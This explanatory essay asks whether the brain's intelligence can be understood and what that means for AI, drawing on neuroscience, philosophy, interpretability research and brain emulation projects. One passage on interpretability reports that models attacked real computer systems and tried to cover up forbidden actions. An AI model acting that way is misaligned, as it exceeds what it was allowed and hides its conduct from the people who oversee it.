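# Can the human brain's intelligence be understood, and what does the answer say about AI progress?

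## What is being claimed?

The brain produces human intelligence, but neuroscience cannot yet fully explain how. Artificial intelligence (AI) research tries to give machines comparable abilities. The two fields have exchanged ideas since the 1940s, and researchers in both have long disputed whether engineers can match a mind before scientists have explained one. The dispute became more important in the 2010s, when several philosophers and computer scientists warned that AI might far exceed human ability and escape human control.

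Some critics of those warnings argue that machines cannot match human intelligence because nobody yet understands it. They add that the warnings draw attention away from the study of the mind, which might provide that understanding.

AGI (artificial general intelligence) is an AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks, and superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at them. The worry about superintelligence goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that beat every person at all such activities would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a successor more capable than itself, and human ability would soon be far behind. The neuroscientist Christof Koch quotes Good's argument in *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, his 2015 Scientific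 American review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Koch reports Bostrom's concern that the danger depends on the machine's goals, and that a simple list of ethical rules would not make those goals safe.

### The critics' position

Jeff Hawkins has held the core of the critics' view since about 1980. He founded Palm Computing and later Numenta, a company that studies the neocortex, the part of the brain where he thinks intelligence arises. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, *We'll never have true AI without first understanding the brain* (2021), he argued that researchers must work out what intelligence is before they try to build it into a machine, and that brains are the best place to look. He compared AI researchers to someone who sees a computer for the first time and decides to build one from scratch without looking inside.

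Hawkins thinks engineers have to understand the brain but emulate only its important parts. "You do not have to emulate the entire brain," OSNews quotes him as saying. In 2021 he believed that he already knew how brains produce intelligence, and he expected machines capable of building a human habitat on Mars by the end of the century.

The computer scientist Erik Larson is more pessimistic. In *The End of Science?*, a chapter of his book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Larson (2021) writes that "no one has the slightest clue how to build an artificial general intelligence" (AGI). He says that current AI works by induction, which means generalising from many examples, while people also use abduction, which means guessing an explanation for a few odd facts. The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a review of the book, retells an Edgar Allan Poe detective story that Larson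 uses as an illustration. The police have a razor, tufts of hair, untouched money and a voice whose language no one can identify, and the detective guesses that the killer was an orangutan. Larson holds that no amount of induction can produce abduction, so AGI requires a fundamental discovery, and he leaves open whether anyone will make it.

Larson also thinks that the myth of coming superintelligence makes the discovery less likely, because a culture that expects machines to take over thinking stops investing in human thinkers. *Ghosts in the machine* (Broad, 2021) reports his similar warning that overconfidence in machines diminishes people's appreciation of human intelligence. His criticism applies to enthusiasts as well as to people who fear superintelligence, since both believe it is coming.

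Numenta has recently described its aims more modestly. In Microsoft Research's podcast *Will machines ever be intelligent?* (2026), Numenta's Subutai Ahmad described two decades of studying neuroscience the way a programmer would, looking for the underlying algorithms. The company is now working to make AI more efficient using what it has learned. That requires brain science to be useful to AI, but not to come before it.

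### Four claims

The position contains four claims, and each could be true or false whatever the fate of the others:

1. The brain's intelligence is a riddle that research could solve.
2. Machines cannot reach human level until somebody solves it.
3. Fears of superintelligence lack support.
4. Those fears draw attention away from solving the riddle.

Some people combine these claims in unexpected ways. Koch wanted a science of intelligence, and he thought that the lack of one hampers the design of general AI and makes every forecast of it uncertain. Yet he added that such AI may not be far off, and he took Bostrom's worry seriously. He also saw the fear as a reason to study brains, not a distraction from it, because people who want to control a superhuman machine need to understand the one form of intelligence they know. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), by contrast,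 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attacked the fears without saying that they took anything away from brain research.

The claims are also in tension with one another. If machines must wait for brain science, and brain science can succeed, the fears are remote only until someone explains how the brain produces intelligence. If humans can never explain it, the fears look much weaker, but so does the complaint about lost attention, since more attention would not have produced an explanation anyway (though medicine might have gained something from the attempt). The complaint about attention also needs different evidence from the other claims. It concerns budgets, careers and headlines, which an investigator could check without any view on whether superintelligence is possible.

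Someone can think that human intelligence can be understood and still deny that AI progress must wait until it is. Chess is an example. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion. Psychologists could not fully explain how a grandmaster spots a strong move at a glance, though it is reasonable to think that one day they will. Deep Blue's engineers did not need that explanation, because they had the machine search through far more continuations than any player could consider and score the resulting positions.

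That refutes the general principle that nobody can match something that no one understands, but not the narrower claim about general intelligence. According to The New Atlantis, Larson replies that games have fixed rules and a set objective, that Manhattan has neither, and that it is not a scaled-up version of Go.

People who reject the second claim have two quite different things in mind. Some expect engineers to find a way of their own, as they did in chess. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris told Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) that AI research is "discovering new routes to intelligence" and is not re-creating human biology. Others expect to copy the brain without understanding it. When Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, argued that nobody could write the necessary software without a deep understanding of cognition, Cannon (2011),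 in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning technology lets people simulate systems they do not understand. (The singularity is the supposed moment at which machines outrun all human capabilities.)

### Neurons, networks and training

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A neuron receives chemical signals on branching arms called dendrites. Some signals make it more likely to fire and others make it less likely. When it fires, an electrical pulse runs down a long fibre called the axon and releases molecules that act on other cells. The junction between two neurons is called a synapse. According to Quanta Magazine, the human brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections.

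A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain or piece of brain and the connections between them. It shows which cells can affect which, but not what their signals mean. Those signals can be subtle even in small animals. For example, a maggot has a neuron with 130 inputs that fires faster the further the maggot's body stretches, so its firing rate measures the stretch.

A brain learns through plasticity, which means lasting changes in its neurons and their connections. Doug Burger, the host of the Microsoft Research podcast, recalls an illustration from one of Hawkins's books. A man fixes a step on his basement staircase that was a few inches out of place. The next time he goes down he nearly falls, because his body expects the old step. On the second trip he wobbles slightly, and by the fourth he notices nothing. His brain changed physically during those few trips.

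An artificial neural network loosely resembles this. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a switch, either on or off, and argued that networks of such switches could carry out simple logic. The science historian Matthew Cobb calls their scheme "complete rubbish" as an account of real nervous systems, but artificial networks grew out of it. An artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results, usually applies a simple function to the total, and passes the outcome to the next layer.

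Training sets the weights. Suppose a single artificial neuron has two inputs and, for simplicity, applies no further function to their weighted sum. The inputs are 1 and 2 and the weights are 0.5 and 0.3, so the output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.1. If the right answer is 2, the output is 0.9 too low. The training program raises each weight in proportion to the error and to its input, because a weight on a larger input has more effect on the output. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight goes up by 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09 and the second by 0.1 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.18. The new output is 0.59 × 1 + 0.48 × 2 = 1.55, which halves the error.

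Deep learning means training large artificial neural networks by automatically adjusting the strengths of their connections, called weights, to reduce error. A method called backpropagation finds how much each weight contributed to the error by starting at the output and working backwards through the network's many layers. Engineers choose the network's layout, the data and the measure of error, but the training process sets the weights, and engineers cannot easily tell from the finished weights how the network gets its answers.

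A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The first output in the example took two multiplications and one addition, or three FLOP. Total FLOP measures the computation used in training, and FLOP per second measures a computer's speed. A computer that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second for a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, performs 10^21 FLOP.

### Three levels of understanding

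"Understanding the brain" can mean several things. The British neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three of them in his book *Vision* (1982), using a cash register as an example.

The most abstract level concerns what the device computes and why. A cash register adds, and Marr showed that the basic rules of addition can be derived from what shoppers would accept as fair. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which goods are rung up should not change the total, and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Buying an item and then returning it for a refund should leave the customer with the money she started with.

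The next level down is the procedure. One cash register might store prices as decimal digits and add them from the right, carrying the one, as children learn to do. Another might work in binary and print the same total.

The lowest level is the physical parts. An old till has cogs, a new one has transistors, and a child with a pencil can follow the same carrying procedure without either. Knowing one level leaves much open about the others. A complete drawing of the cogs would not contain the word "addition", though a patient engineer might work out from it that the till adds.

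A connectome belongs to the physical level, which is the only level Cannon's scanning proposal needs. Hawkins wants to understand the procedure the brain uses, and is willing to leave out most of the biology. Deep learning starts from the abstract level. Engineers specify what the network should compute through a measure of error, and training then finds a procedure that nobody wrote down.

The claim that we must understand the brain before we can build intelligent machines means different things depending on the level of understanding required. If all three levels are required, the claim is hard to believe, because engineers can build an electronic till that adds without having studied the cogs of a mechanical one. Hawkins makes a more serious claim, that the brain uses particular procedures and that engineers will not reach real intelligence by any others.

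### Intelligence and consciousness

For all four claims, intelligence means what a system can do. Consciousness is whether it feels like anything to be that system. The two may be connected, but we can ask about them separately. Koch lists whether an AI would feel anything, and whether that would affect its actions, as further questions. Spectators in 1997 could see that Deep Blue had won without knowing whether it felt anything. A person in severe pain is vividly conscious but may be unable to do a simple sum.

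The word "riddle" blurs the difference between explaining why brain activity feels like something and explaining how it solves a crossword. The first problem may be much harder, and failure to solve it would be weak evidence about progress on the second. Larson makes the two easy to confuse by placing the problem of inference beside the problem of consciousness among the "grand mysteries".

The computer scientist Stuart Russell defines intelligence by performance, as the efficient pursuit of objectives. Larson objects that this covers everything from Einstein working out relativity to a daisy turning toward the sun. The objection doesn't apply to AGI and superintelligence, because they are defined by comparison with what people can do across nearly all mental tasks.

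Hawkins rejects performance as a test of intelligence. He told MIT Technology Review that a program can beat people at Go, or fool a judge in conversation, through clever engineering without being intelligent. He can use the word that way, but if "intelligent" means "works as a brain works", then an intelligent machine must work like a brain by definition, and his claim is no longer relevant to the fears. Bostrom's worry, as Koch explains it, applies to any machine that can outthink people, however it thinks.

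## Could people ever understand how the brain produces intelligence?

Critics who want more study of the mind assume that such study could succeed. A well-known saying suggests that it could not: if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. George Pugh printed the saying in a 1977 book and credited it to his father, the physicist Emerson Pugh. The saying plays on the odd fact that whatever studies the mind is itself a mind, as de León (1995) points out in *The Limits of Thought and the Mind–Body Problem*.

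People can understand something together even if nobody holds all of it in their head, which the saying assumes someone must. Nobody understands a whole airliner alone. One engineer knows the engines, another knows the wings, and drawings and computers store details that neither remembers. Some biologists hope to study the human body the same way. *Understanding complexity in neurodegenerative diseases* describes plans for a computer replica of the whole body, so that researchers wouldn't have to hold the model in their heads.

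Scientists can also describe a complicated system with a few short principles. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, yet a physicist can predict its pressure from the temperature, the volume and the amount of gas, without tracking any of them. In the same way, a person who could never memorise a description of every synapse in her brain could still learn the principles by which brains work, if those principles are short enough to learn. Whether they are depends on facts about brains, and the saying gives no evidence either way.

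### Minds with built-in limits

Some philosophers think the obstacle is the kind of mind people have, however many people work together. The best-known argument is Colin McGinn's in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys presumably cannot grasp what an electron is, but electrons still exist. There may likewise be true theories that humans cannot grasp, and McGinn thinks the explanation of consciousness is one of them.

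He argues by elimination. Some natural property of the brain must account for consciousness, and people might look for it in three ways:

- They could examine their own experience. But introspection only reveals the experience, and never how it depends on the brain.
- They could examine the brain. But the senses present things arranged in space, and McGinn thinks that no arrangement of things in space could make it intelligible that a brain feels anything.
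- They could infer the property from what they observe, as scientists arrived at molecules by imagining much smaller versions of ordinary objects. But scientists infer only what they need to explain their data, and McGinn holds that they never need consciousness to explain physical data about the brain.

The last step is also why the argument does not extend to intelligence. McGinn writes that "everything physical has a purely physical explanation." When someone solves a crossword, her hand moves and ink appears in the right squares. Those are physical events, so by McGinn's principle ordinary inference can lead us to whatever in her brain explains them. He seems to agree, since he says that people are good at explaining actions by beliefs and desires and "not entirely out of our depth" with theories of language, although he thinks both are more complex products of evolution than consciousness.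 He thinks the mind-body problem is hard because of its type, not its size, and that even a large increase in general intelligence would not help.

McGinn later extended his claim to intentionality, the way thoughts are about things. According to *Too hard for our kind of mind*, Jerry Fodor's review of one of McGinn's books in the London Review of Books, the claim is that if people cannot fully explain consciousness, they cannot fully explain intentionality either. Even if nobody can ever fully explain what makes a taxi driver's thought a thought about the station, an account of how her brain finds the quickest route there would still explain part of her intelligence.

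In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) reply to McGinn that people may be able to state, test and use a theory even if they are unable to find it intuitively satisfying. They argue that McGinn conflates the two.

The linguist Noam Chomsky gives an example of that, though he sides with McGinn. Since the 1970s he has divided open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) recalls that Newton thought it absurd for one body to act on another across empty space. Newton's law of gravity implied that bodies did so, and he never found a mechanism. Physicists then stopped asking for a world they could picture and settled for theories they could understand. If brain science ended up in the same position, its theories might be as useful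 as Newton's.

Chomsky bases his case for mysteries on biology. The genes that let a human embryo grow arms prevent it from growing wings, and he expects mental abilities to have limits for the same reason. Rats never learn to run a maze that depends on prime numbers, however long they train, because they lack the concept. Mysteries differ between species, and an intelligence built differently from ours might find human mysteries easy.

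Chomsky's main example is closer to intelligence than McGinn's. People constantly say new things that suit their circumstances but aren't caused by them. Following Descartes, Chomsky calls this the creative aspect of language use. He suggests that free actions, including speech, might be neither determined nor random, and people may have no concepts besides determinism and randomness to explain them with.

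Chomsky presents this only as a possibility. The argument from biology shows that human understanding has limits, but not where they are. People, unlike rats, also build instruments, and Chomsky notes that humans cannot navigate as ants and bees do but can sometimes match them with equipment. In his example, why a woman chose to make a particular remark at dinner may be a mystery, but linguists have made progress on how she put the sentence together and how her husband understood it. Language models calculate how likely each possible next word is and usually pick among the likely ones partly at random. They use only determinism and chance, yet they write new sentences that suit the occasion. This does not explain human speech, but it weakens the suspicion that such sentences require anything beyond these two.

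Chomsky's pessimism in *Linguistics and Brain Science* is more ordinary. He thinks understanding the brain's higher faculties is the most remote goal of brain science, probably by orders of magnitude. A remote goal may still be reachable, but the brain has so many parts that even this possibility needs an argument.

### Ten million years of experiments

Physicists can deal with a litre of air easily, but that may be a misleading guide to the brain, because a brain's parts, unlike gas molecules, differ from one another. In *Modular Biological Complexity*, Koch (2012) responded to predictions that computers would fully simulate the human brain within a decade. He argued that living things have very many different components, which interact over distances from nanometres to metres and over times from microseconds to years. He thought complete understanding would require probing a large fraction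 of those interactions.

The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar goes through Koch's calculation in Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*. Koch used Bell numbers, which count the ways of sorting things into groups. Three things can be sorted in five ways: all together, all apart, or as a pair and a single, which can happen in three ways. Ten things can be sorted in 115,975 ways. The calculation puts the visual cortex at 2 million neurons, and the Bell number for 2 million things has millions of digits. Koch estimated that researchers would need about 10 million years, even if technology kept improving in line with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip.

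Koch, by then chief science officer of an institute that was mapping the visual cortex, did not think this made the brain incomprehensible. He proposed looking for modules, groups of parts that work as units, as in an electronic circuit. Suppose that ten components form two modules of five, and that each module affects the other only as a whole. There are 52 ways to group five things, so researchers would have 52 possibilities to check inside each module and 2 between the modules, for a total of 106 instead of 115,975.

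Modules are rarely fully independent. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI, described the more realistic case, the nearly decomposable system, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). *Evolutionary and Developmental Modules* sets out his distinctions. In a fully decomposable system, interactions between components are negligible compared with those inside them. In a nearly decomposable system they are weak but not negligible, and in an undecomposable system they are as strong as those inside the components.

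Simon illustrated this with a building whose well-insulated rooms are each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Heat spreads quickly between the cubicles in a room but slowly between rooms. To predict temperatures over the next few minutes, someone can study one room and ignore the rest. For predictions over the next day, they can treat each room as having a single temperature and ignore its cubicles. Both methods are slightly inaccurate, but they are far easier than tracking every cubicle in the building.

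Simon expected evolution to produce systems like this. In his parable, two watchmakers are often interrupted by the telephone. One builds each watch from a thousand loose parts, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. The other makes stable units of ten parts and joins those together, so he loses little work when interrupted, and he prospers. Simon also warned that if there are important complex systems without this kind of structure, people may largely fail to observe or understand them.

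It is unclear how modular the brain is. Jogalekar points out that nobody knows exactly how to define its modules, that adding one more protein to a pair of neurons might change their behaviour in unexpected ways, and that the modules may change over time. Dean, Corrado and Shlens (2012) count modularity among the disputed ideas in *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*. Another is that the cortex looks so regular because it runs a single algorithm on many kinds of input. If so, that would also make the brain easier to understand, because researchers could study one patch closely and apply what they learned to the others.

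So 10 million years is the time it would take to check everything in a brain with no structure to exploit. Allen and Greaves's "complexity brake", their claim that understanding the brain gets harder the more people learn about it, is a more moderate worry that does not depend on this calculation.

### The 750-megabyte argument

The size of the genome is a reason to think the brain has such structure. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, and each takes 2 bits to record because it is one of four possibilities. The genome therefore holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The inherited instructions for the whole body, including the brain, have to fit into that.

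A list of the brain's connections would be too large to fit in the genome. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits, so listing the target of each of 100 trillion connections would take about 460 million megabytes, some 600,000 times the size of the genome. Genes must therefore encode general rules that the growing brain applies over and over, rather than specify each connection.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that the singularity will come this century, used this argument in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011), his reply to Allen and Greaves. He pointed out that the genome is very repetitive and estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which concern the brain. He concluded that the brain's design is less complex than many existing programs, and that people could therefore understand it.

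The bound applies only to what people inherit. An adult's synapses also hold information that was never in her genes, such as her knowledge of Portuguese, the way to her office and her cousins' faces. Kurzweil accepts this and replies that AI systems learn from experience too.

A more serious objection is that a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to analyse. The biologist PZ Myers raised this objection in 2010 against an earlier version of Kurzweil's argument. Genes specify proteins, and a brain forms through years of interaction among proteins, cells and surroundings, so nobody can tell from the DNA sequence how the brain works.

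Arithmetic has much simpler cases. One rule halves a whole number if it is even, and multiplies it by three and adds one if it is odd. Applying the rule repeatedly, starting from 26, leads to 1 in 10 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. The rule is easy to learn, but nothing in it makes that difference obvious.

The genome argument therefore makes it likely that compact principles of brain design exist. It does not show that anyone can find them, or that knowing them would be enough to predict what a finished brain will do.

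### What neuroscience would make of a microchip

If the principles exist, perhaps more data will reveal them. In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, Kording (2011) expected new techniques to make data so plentiful that interpreting it would become the bottleneck. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) later tested neuroscience's standard methods on a microprocessor, a system they could know everything about.

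They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the wiring of its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator that could run old video games. This gave Jonas and Kording the equivalent of a connectome. They could also record every transistor at every moment and disable any of them. They used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

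Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and passes numbers between small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether neuroscientists' methods would lead to that description.

| Method | What it found | What was really going on |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their wiring | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
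| Disable one transistor at a time | 1,560 stopped all three games, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 made no difference | Transistors do simple jobs such as adding, and none belongs to a particular game |
| Compare a transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few matched it closely | None of the examples examined was directly related to brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms much like brain waves | By-products of the computation |
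| Check whether activity in one region helps to predict activity in another | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds results | True, but in one game the method missed the effect in the other direction |
| Reduce all the activity to six underlying signals | Some matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip computes |

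The result for the 186 transistors would be easy to misread. A researcher who found one that only *Donkey Kong* needed might announce a Donkey Kong transistor. It is more likely to be part of something like an adder, which the other two games happened not to need in the short test. (Jonas and Kording counted a game as working if it drew its first frame.)

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" discusses at length the limits of comparing chips with brains. A neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, and evolution doesn't work like a small team of engineers. The researchers also applied neuroscience's methods naively. Their simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they saw only what the chip did as each game started up. They could not make the chip perform one operation repeatedly, which would have made the effects of damage much easier to interpret. A better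 theory would also have helped, because someone who knows that chips contain adders can look for one.

None of this suggests that the brain is beyond understanding, since thousands of students understand the chip. The chip has clear modules, but the methods mostly failed to reveal how they work together, so a similar failure in the brain would be poor evidence that the brain has no modules. The study does undermine the hope that complete data will be enough. Jonas and Kording had a perfect wiring diagram and could simulate the chip with it, but they still could not derive an explanation of how the chip works.

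### Networks that anyone can inspect

Engineers designed the 6502 to make sense to other engineers. Trained neural networks are a closer parallel to the brain, because nobody designed their inner workings. Researchers can also read every weight, run the same input a thousand times and switch off any part. Interpretability research tries to explain what goes on inside these networks. As The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes, it often uses brain scientists' tools, including the analysis of single neurons and deliberate damage to circuits.

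Researchers have explained some small networks almost completely. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one network adds numbers as if on a clock face with 113 hours. It turns each number into angles and combines them by trigonometry, a method few people would have guessed. According to *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026), many of the successes in brain research also concern simple, well-defined procedures, such as tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Nobody has an equally exact definition of what the brain computes when it sees or talks.

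Large networks have been hard to understand. The AI company Anthropic has one of the best-known interpretability teams, and the team's research page, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, states that nobody really knows how modern language models work internally. For years the team's main aim was to understand these models fully, by breaking them into components and describing how the components interact. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account had proved difficult and that the team was now concentrating on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

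This does not prove that full understanding is impossible, because it was partly a response to urgent problems. Models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Lindsey's team needed to find out why. Models had also become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people could learn less from reading what they wrote.

Partial understanding keeps improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a better version of a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a tool like this might pick up "Texas" before the model answers "Austin". That is useful, but it falls well short of explaining how the model got from "Texas" to "Austin".

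Able researchers have complete access to artificial neural networks, but after several years of work they still have not fully explained a large one. Brains are much harder to observe, so a full explanation of a particular adult brain seems even further off.

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording think this may be the wrong goal. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), they point out that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, its millions of weights contain what it has learned about a great many objects, and there may be no short description of them. But the network's layout, the measure of error and the rule for adjusting the weights are easy to state, and together with the training data they explain why the trained network can do what it does. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that neuroscientists look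 for the equivalents in the brain: its basic architecture, its rules of plasticity and whatever those rules improve.

This is a more hopeful target, and it fits the genome argument, since genes would have to specify those things. It may leave out a lot, because evolution has had time to build in particular skills that no general learning rule would explain. A foal, for example, can stand within hours of birth. Someone who knew the brain's learning rules might also have no idea why one man's brain produced a particular joke. But she would know a lot about how people become able to make jokes, which is closer to what Hawkins wants to learn from the brain.

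## How far has brain research got?

Neuroscientists have complete wiring diagrams of a worm's brain and a fly's, and computer models that predict some of what those brains do. They have nothing comparable for human thought. Sripada (2026) writes in *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind* that cognitive science has powerful theories of a few limited aspects of the mind, but until recently had very little to offer on how people reason, create or use language.

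One way to judge the distance left is to look at whole brain emulation. This means a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does. Such a program would not be an explanation in itself, but building one takes much of the same data. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, divide the job into recording what neurons do, mapping how they connect, and building a model from both. They cover five animals, and their online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives most of these figures:

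| Animal | Neurons | Largest wiring map | Most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Whole nervous system, from about ten worms | Reproduce a few basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain, with corrections still under way | Basic models of the whole brain |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain, from a male and a female | Predict activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
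| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre out of about 440 | Cover parts of the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre out of more than a million | Use simplified neurons and estimated wiring |

### Maps of the worm, the fly and the mouse

To make a connectome, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software follows every neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, so people check its work, a step called proofreading.

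Researchers published the first connectome, a worm's, in 1986. Four decades later, nobody has a program that reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour, as sceptics of brain emulation often point out. The problem is missing data rather than computing power, since the worm has only 300 neurons. A wiring diagram leaves out most of the numbers a model needs, such as how strongly each synapse acts and how fast a neuron recovers after it fires. It may not even show whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. If researchers were unsure about that for just 20 connections, there would be 2^20 possible circuits, or more than a million.

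Recordings of living worms could determine many of these numbers, but they are hard to get. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that the best recordings capture about half the neurons of a worm that is held still, and less than a third when it can crawl. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into shapes that no current software can track. Schons's conclusion that the worm is a harder case than its size suggests is plausible, and it implies that the map alone is not enough.

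Research on the fruit fly has gone better. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of an entire adult fruit fly brain, with about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model the same year. Each digital neuron added up its inputs, some of which encouraged firing while others suppressed it, and fired if the total was high enough. The researchers switched on the neurons that taste sugar and let the activity spread through the model. Schons writes that the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and that the model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming.

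This was a real prediction from a map, but a narrow one. Most of the virtual brain was silent during the test, so that it would not interfere with feeding. The model could not fly, court or learn. The path from tasting sugar to sticking out a tongue is also short, so a simple model is more likely to succeed there. Such models may work less well for worms, despite their small size, because most worm neurons send graded signals instead of the all-or-nothing pulses that a simple firing rule describes.

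Janne Lappalainen and colleagues found another way to fill in the missing numbers. Also in 2024, they took the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting visual circuits and used deep learning to adjust the missing numbers until the network could detect motion in films. Although they didn't train it on any recordings of neurons, its artificial neurons behaved much like the real ones in 26 earlier studies. The method worked because the researchers already knew what the circuit was for and could write that down as a measure of error. Nobody can yet write down such a measure for most of what a human brain does.

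The largest map of mouse brain tissue so far covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex and comes from the MICrONS project, which published its main results in 2025. In 1979, the biologist Francis Crick gave such a map, together with the firing of all the neurons in it, as an example of an impossible request. The tissue contains about 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than a fly's brain, but it has 523 million synapses, ten times as many as the fly's. The team also recorded the activity of neurons in the tissue while the mouse was alive, so researchers can compare what a neuron did with what it was connected to. Zanichelli and colleagues say such paired data are exceptionally rare, and they still consider working out a neuron's function from its structure an unsolved problem.

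### Why a map doesn't explain learning

A fruit fly that gets an electric shock whenever it smells a certain odour learns to avoid the odour, and this learning changes some of its synapses. Even if the changes were large enough to appear in a map of its brain made afterwards, the map would not show that they were new or what caused them. A model built from that map with fixed connections would keep avoiding the odour, however often the odour came without a shock.

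To explain how flies learn, researchers need the rules of plasticity: which events strengthen or weaken which synapses, and by how much. These rules would apply to a fly whatever it had learned, whereas a map describes one fly at one moment. This limitation of maps matters more in people, because they learn much more. A complete map of the brain of a woman who reads Korean would contain her ability to read it, spread over an unknown number of synapses, but would not explain how a child who cannot read learns to.

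Researchers also cannot map the same brain before and after it learns, because mapping destroys it. They have to compare different animals, or watch a few synapses at a time in a living one. Schons counts plasticity, hormones and some cells other than neurons among the things any emulation must include, and he knows of no existing model that has them all.

Better maps may not answer the central question, because the learning rules are missing and because people still have to make sense of the finished map. The methods that Jonas and Kording tried on a microprocessor mostly failed at that second task.

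### The Human Brain Project

The best-known attempt to simulate a human brain started with far less data than researchers have now. *Prediction is difficult, especially about the future* recounts that in February 2013 the European Union announced a billion euros for the Human Brain Project, a planned ten-year effort whose most prominent aim was to build large simulations of rodent and human brains. Its leader, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had already run a predecessor, Blue Brain. In 2009 he told a TED audience that if Blue Brain succeeded, he would send them a hologram of an emulated brain in ten years.

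The promised hologram never appeared. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) looks back at the project through a 2014 book of essays whose authors had invited readers to check their forecasts a decade later. The book's afterword, by Christof Koch and the psychologist Gary Marcus, was written as a time traveller's report. It predicted that the simulations would be inaccurate and short of computing power, and that the public would withdraw its support in the 2020s. The backlash came much sooner, when neuroscientists protested in open letters. Markram lost the leadership in 2015, and the project turned partly towards building software and databases for other researchers.

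Mineault partly blames poor management. More than a hundred institutions were involved, and Markram had promised too much. But Mineault thinks the deeper mistake was to rely on computation alone. The simulations needed many details about the inside of neurons that nobody could then measure, and the project never planned to measure them. The neuroscientist Matteo Carandini made this criticism in the 2014 book. He doubted that a vast simulation full of mostly unknown details would reveal what the brain computes.

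According to *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise*, several of the project's scientists wrote that researchers can study single neurons and whole animals, but need large simulations to show how one produces the other. They compared this to weather forecasting, which starts from the physics and chemistry of small areas. But forecasters know the equations that govern air and correct their models every day with new measurements, and the project lacked equivalents for the brain. In the same article, a researcher who simulates how brains combine sight and sound said she could do her work with hundreds of thousands of neurons and did not see what 70 billion would add. Reviewers of a recent paper from the collaboration found its results solid, but thought that a much smaller part of the model would probably have produced them.

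Later work confirms that matching the brain's size was the easier part. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University used a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics chips to simulate 86 billion neurons, as many as a person has, but the simulation could not do anything a person does. It took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. The researchers had to guess the wiring from a scan of one researcher's brain, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, and they gave each neuron far fewer synapses than a real one has.

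Other forecasts from 2014 came true. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, had published plans to catalogue the types of cell in the mouse brain, their connections and their responses to images. It did so, and anyone can now download the results. Mineault argues that an organisation with a detailed plan and a budget can usually meet its goals. The Human Brain Project shows that money alone is not enough, but the institute also had a different kind of goal. It promised measurements, which can be made without discovering how the brain works.

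### Costs, recordings and dates

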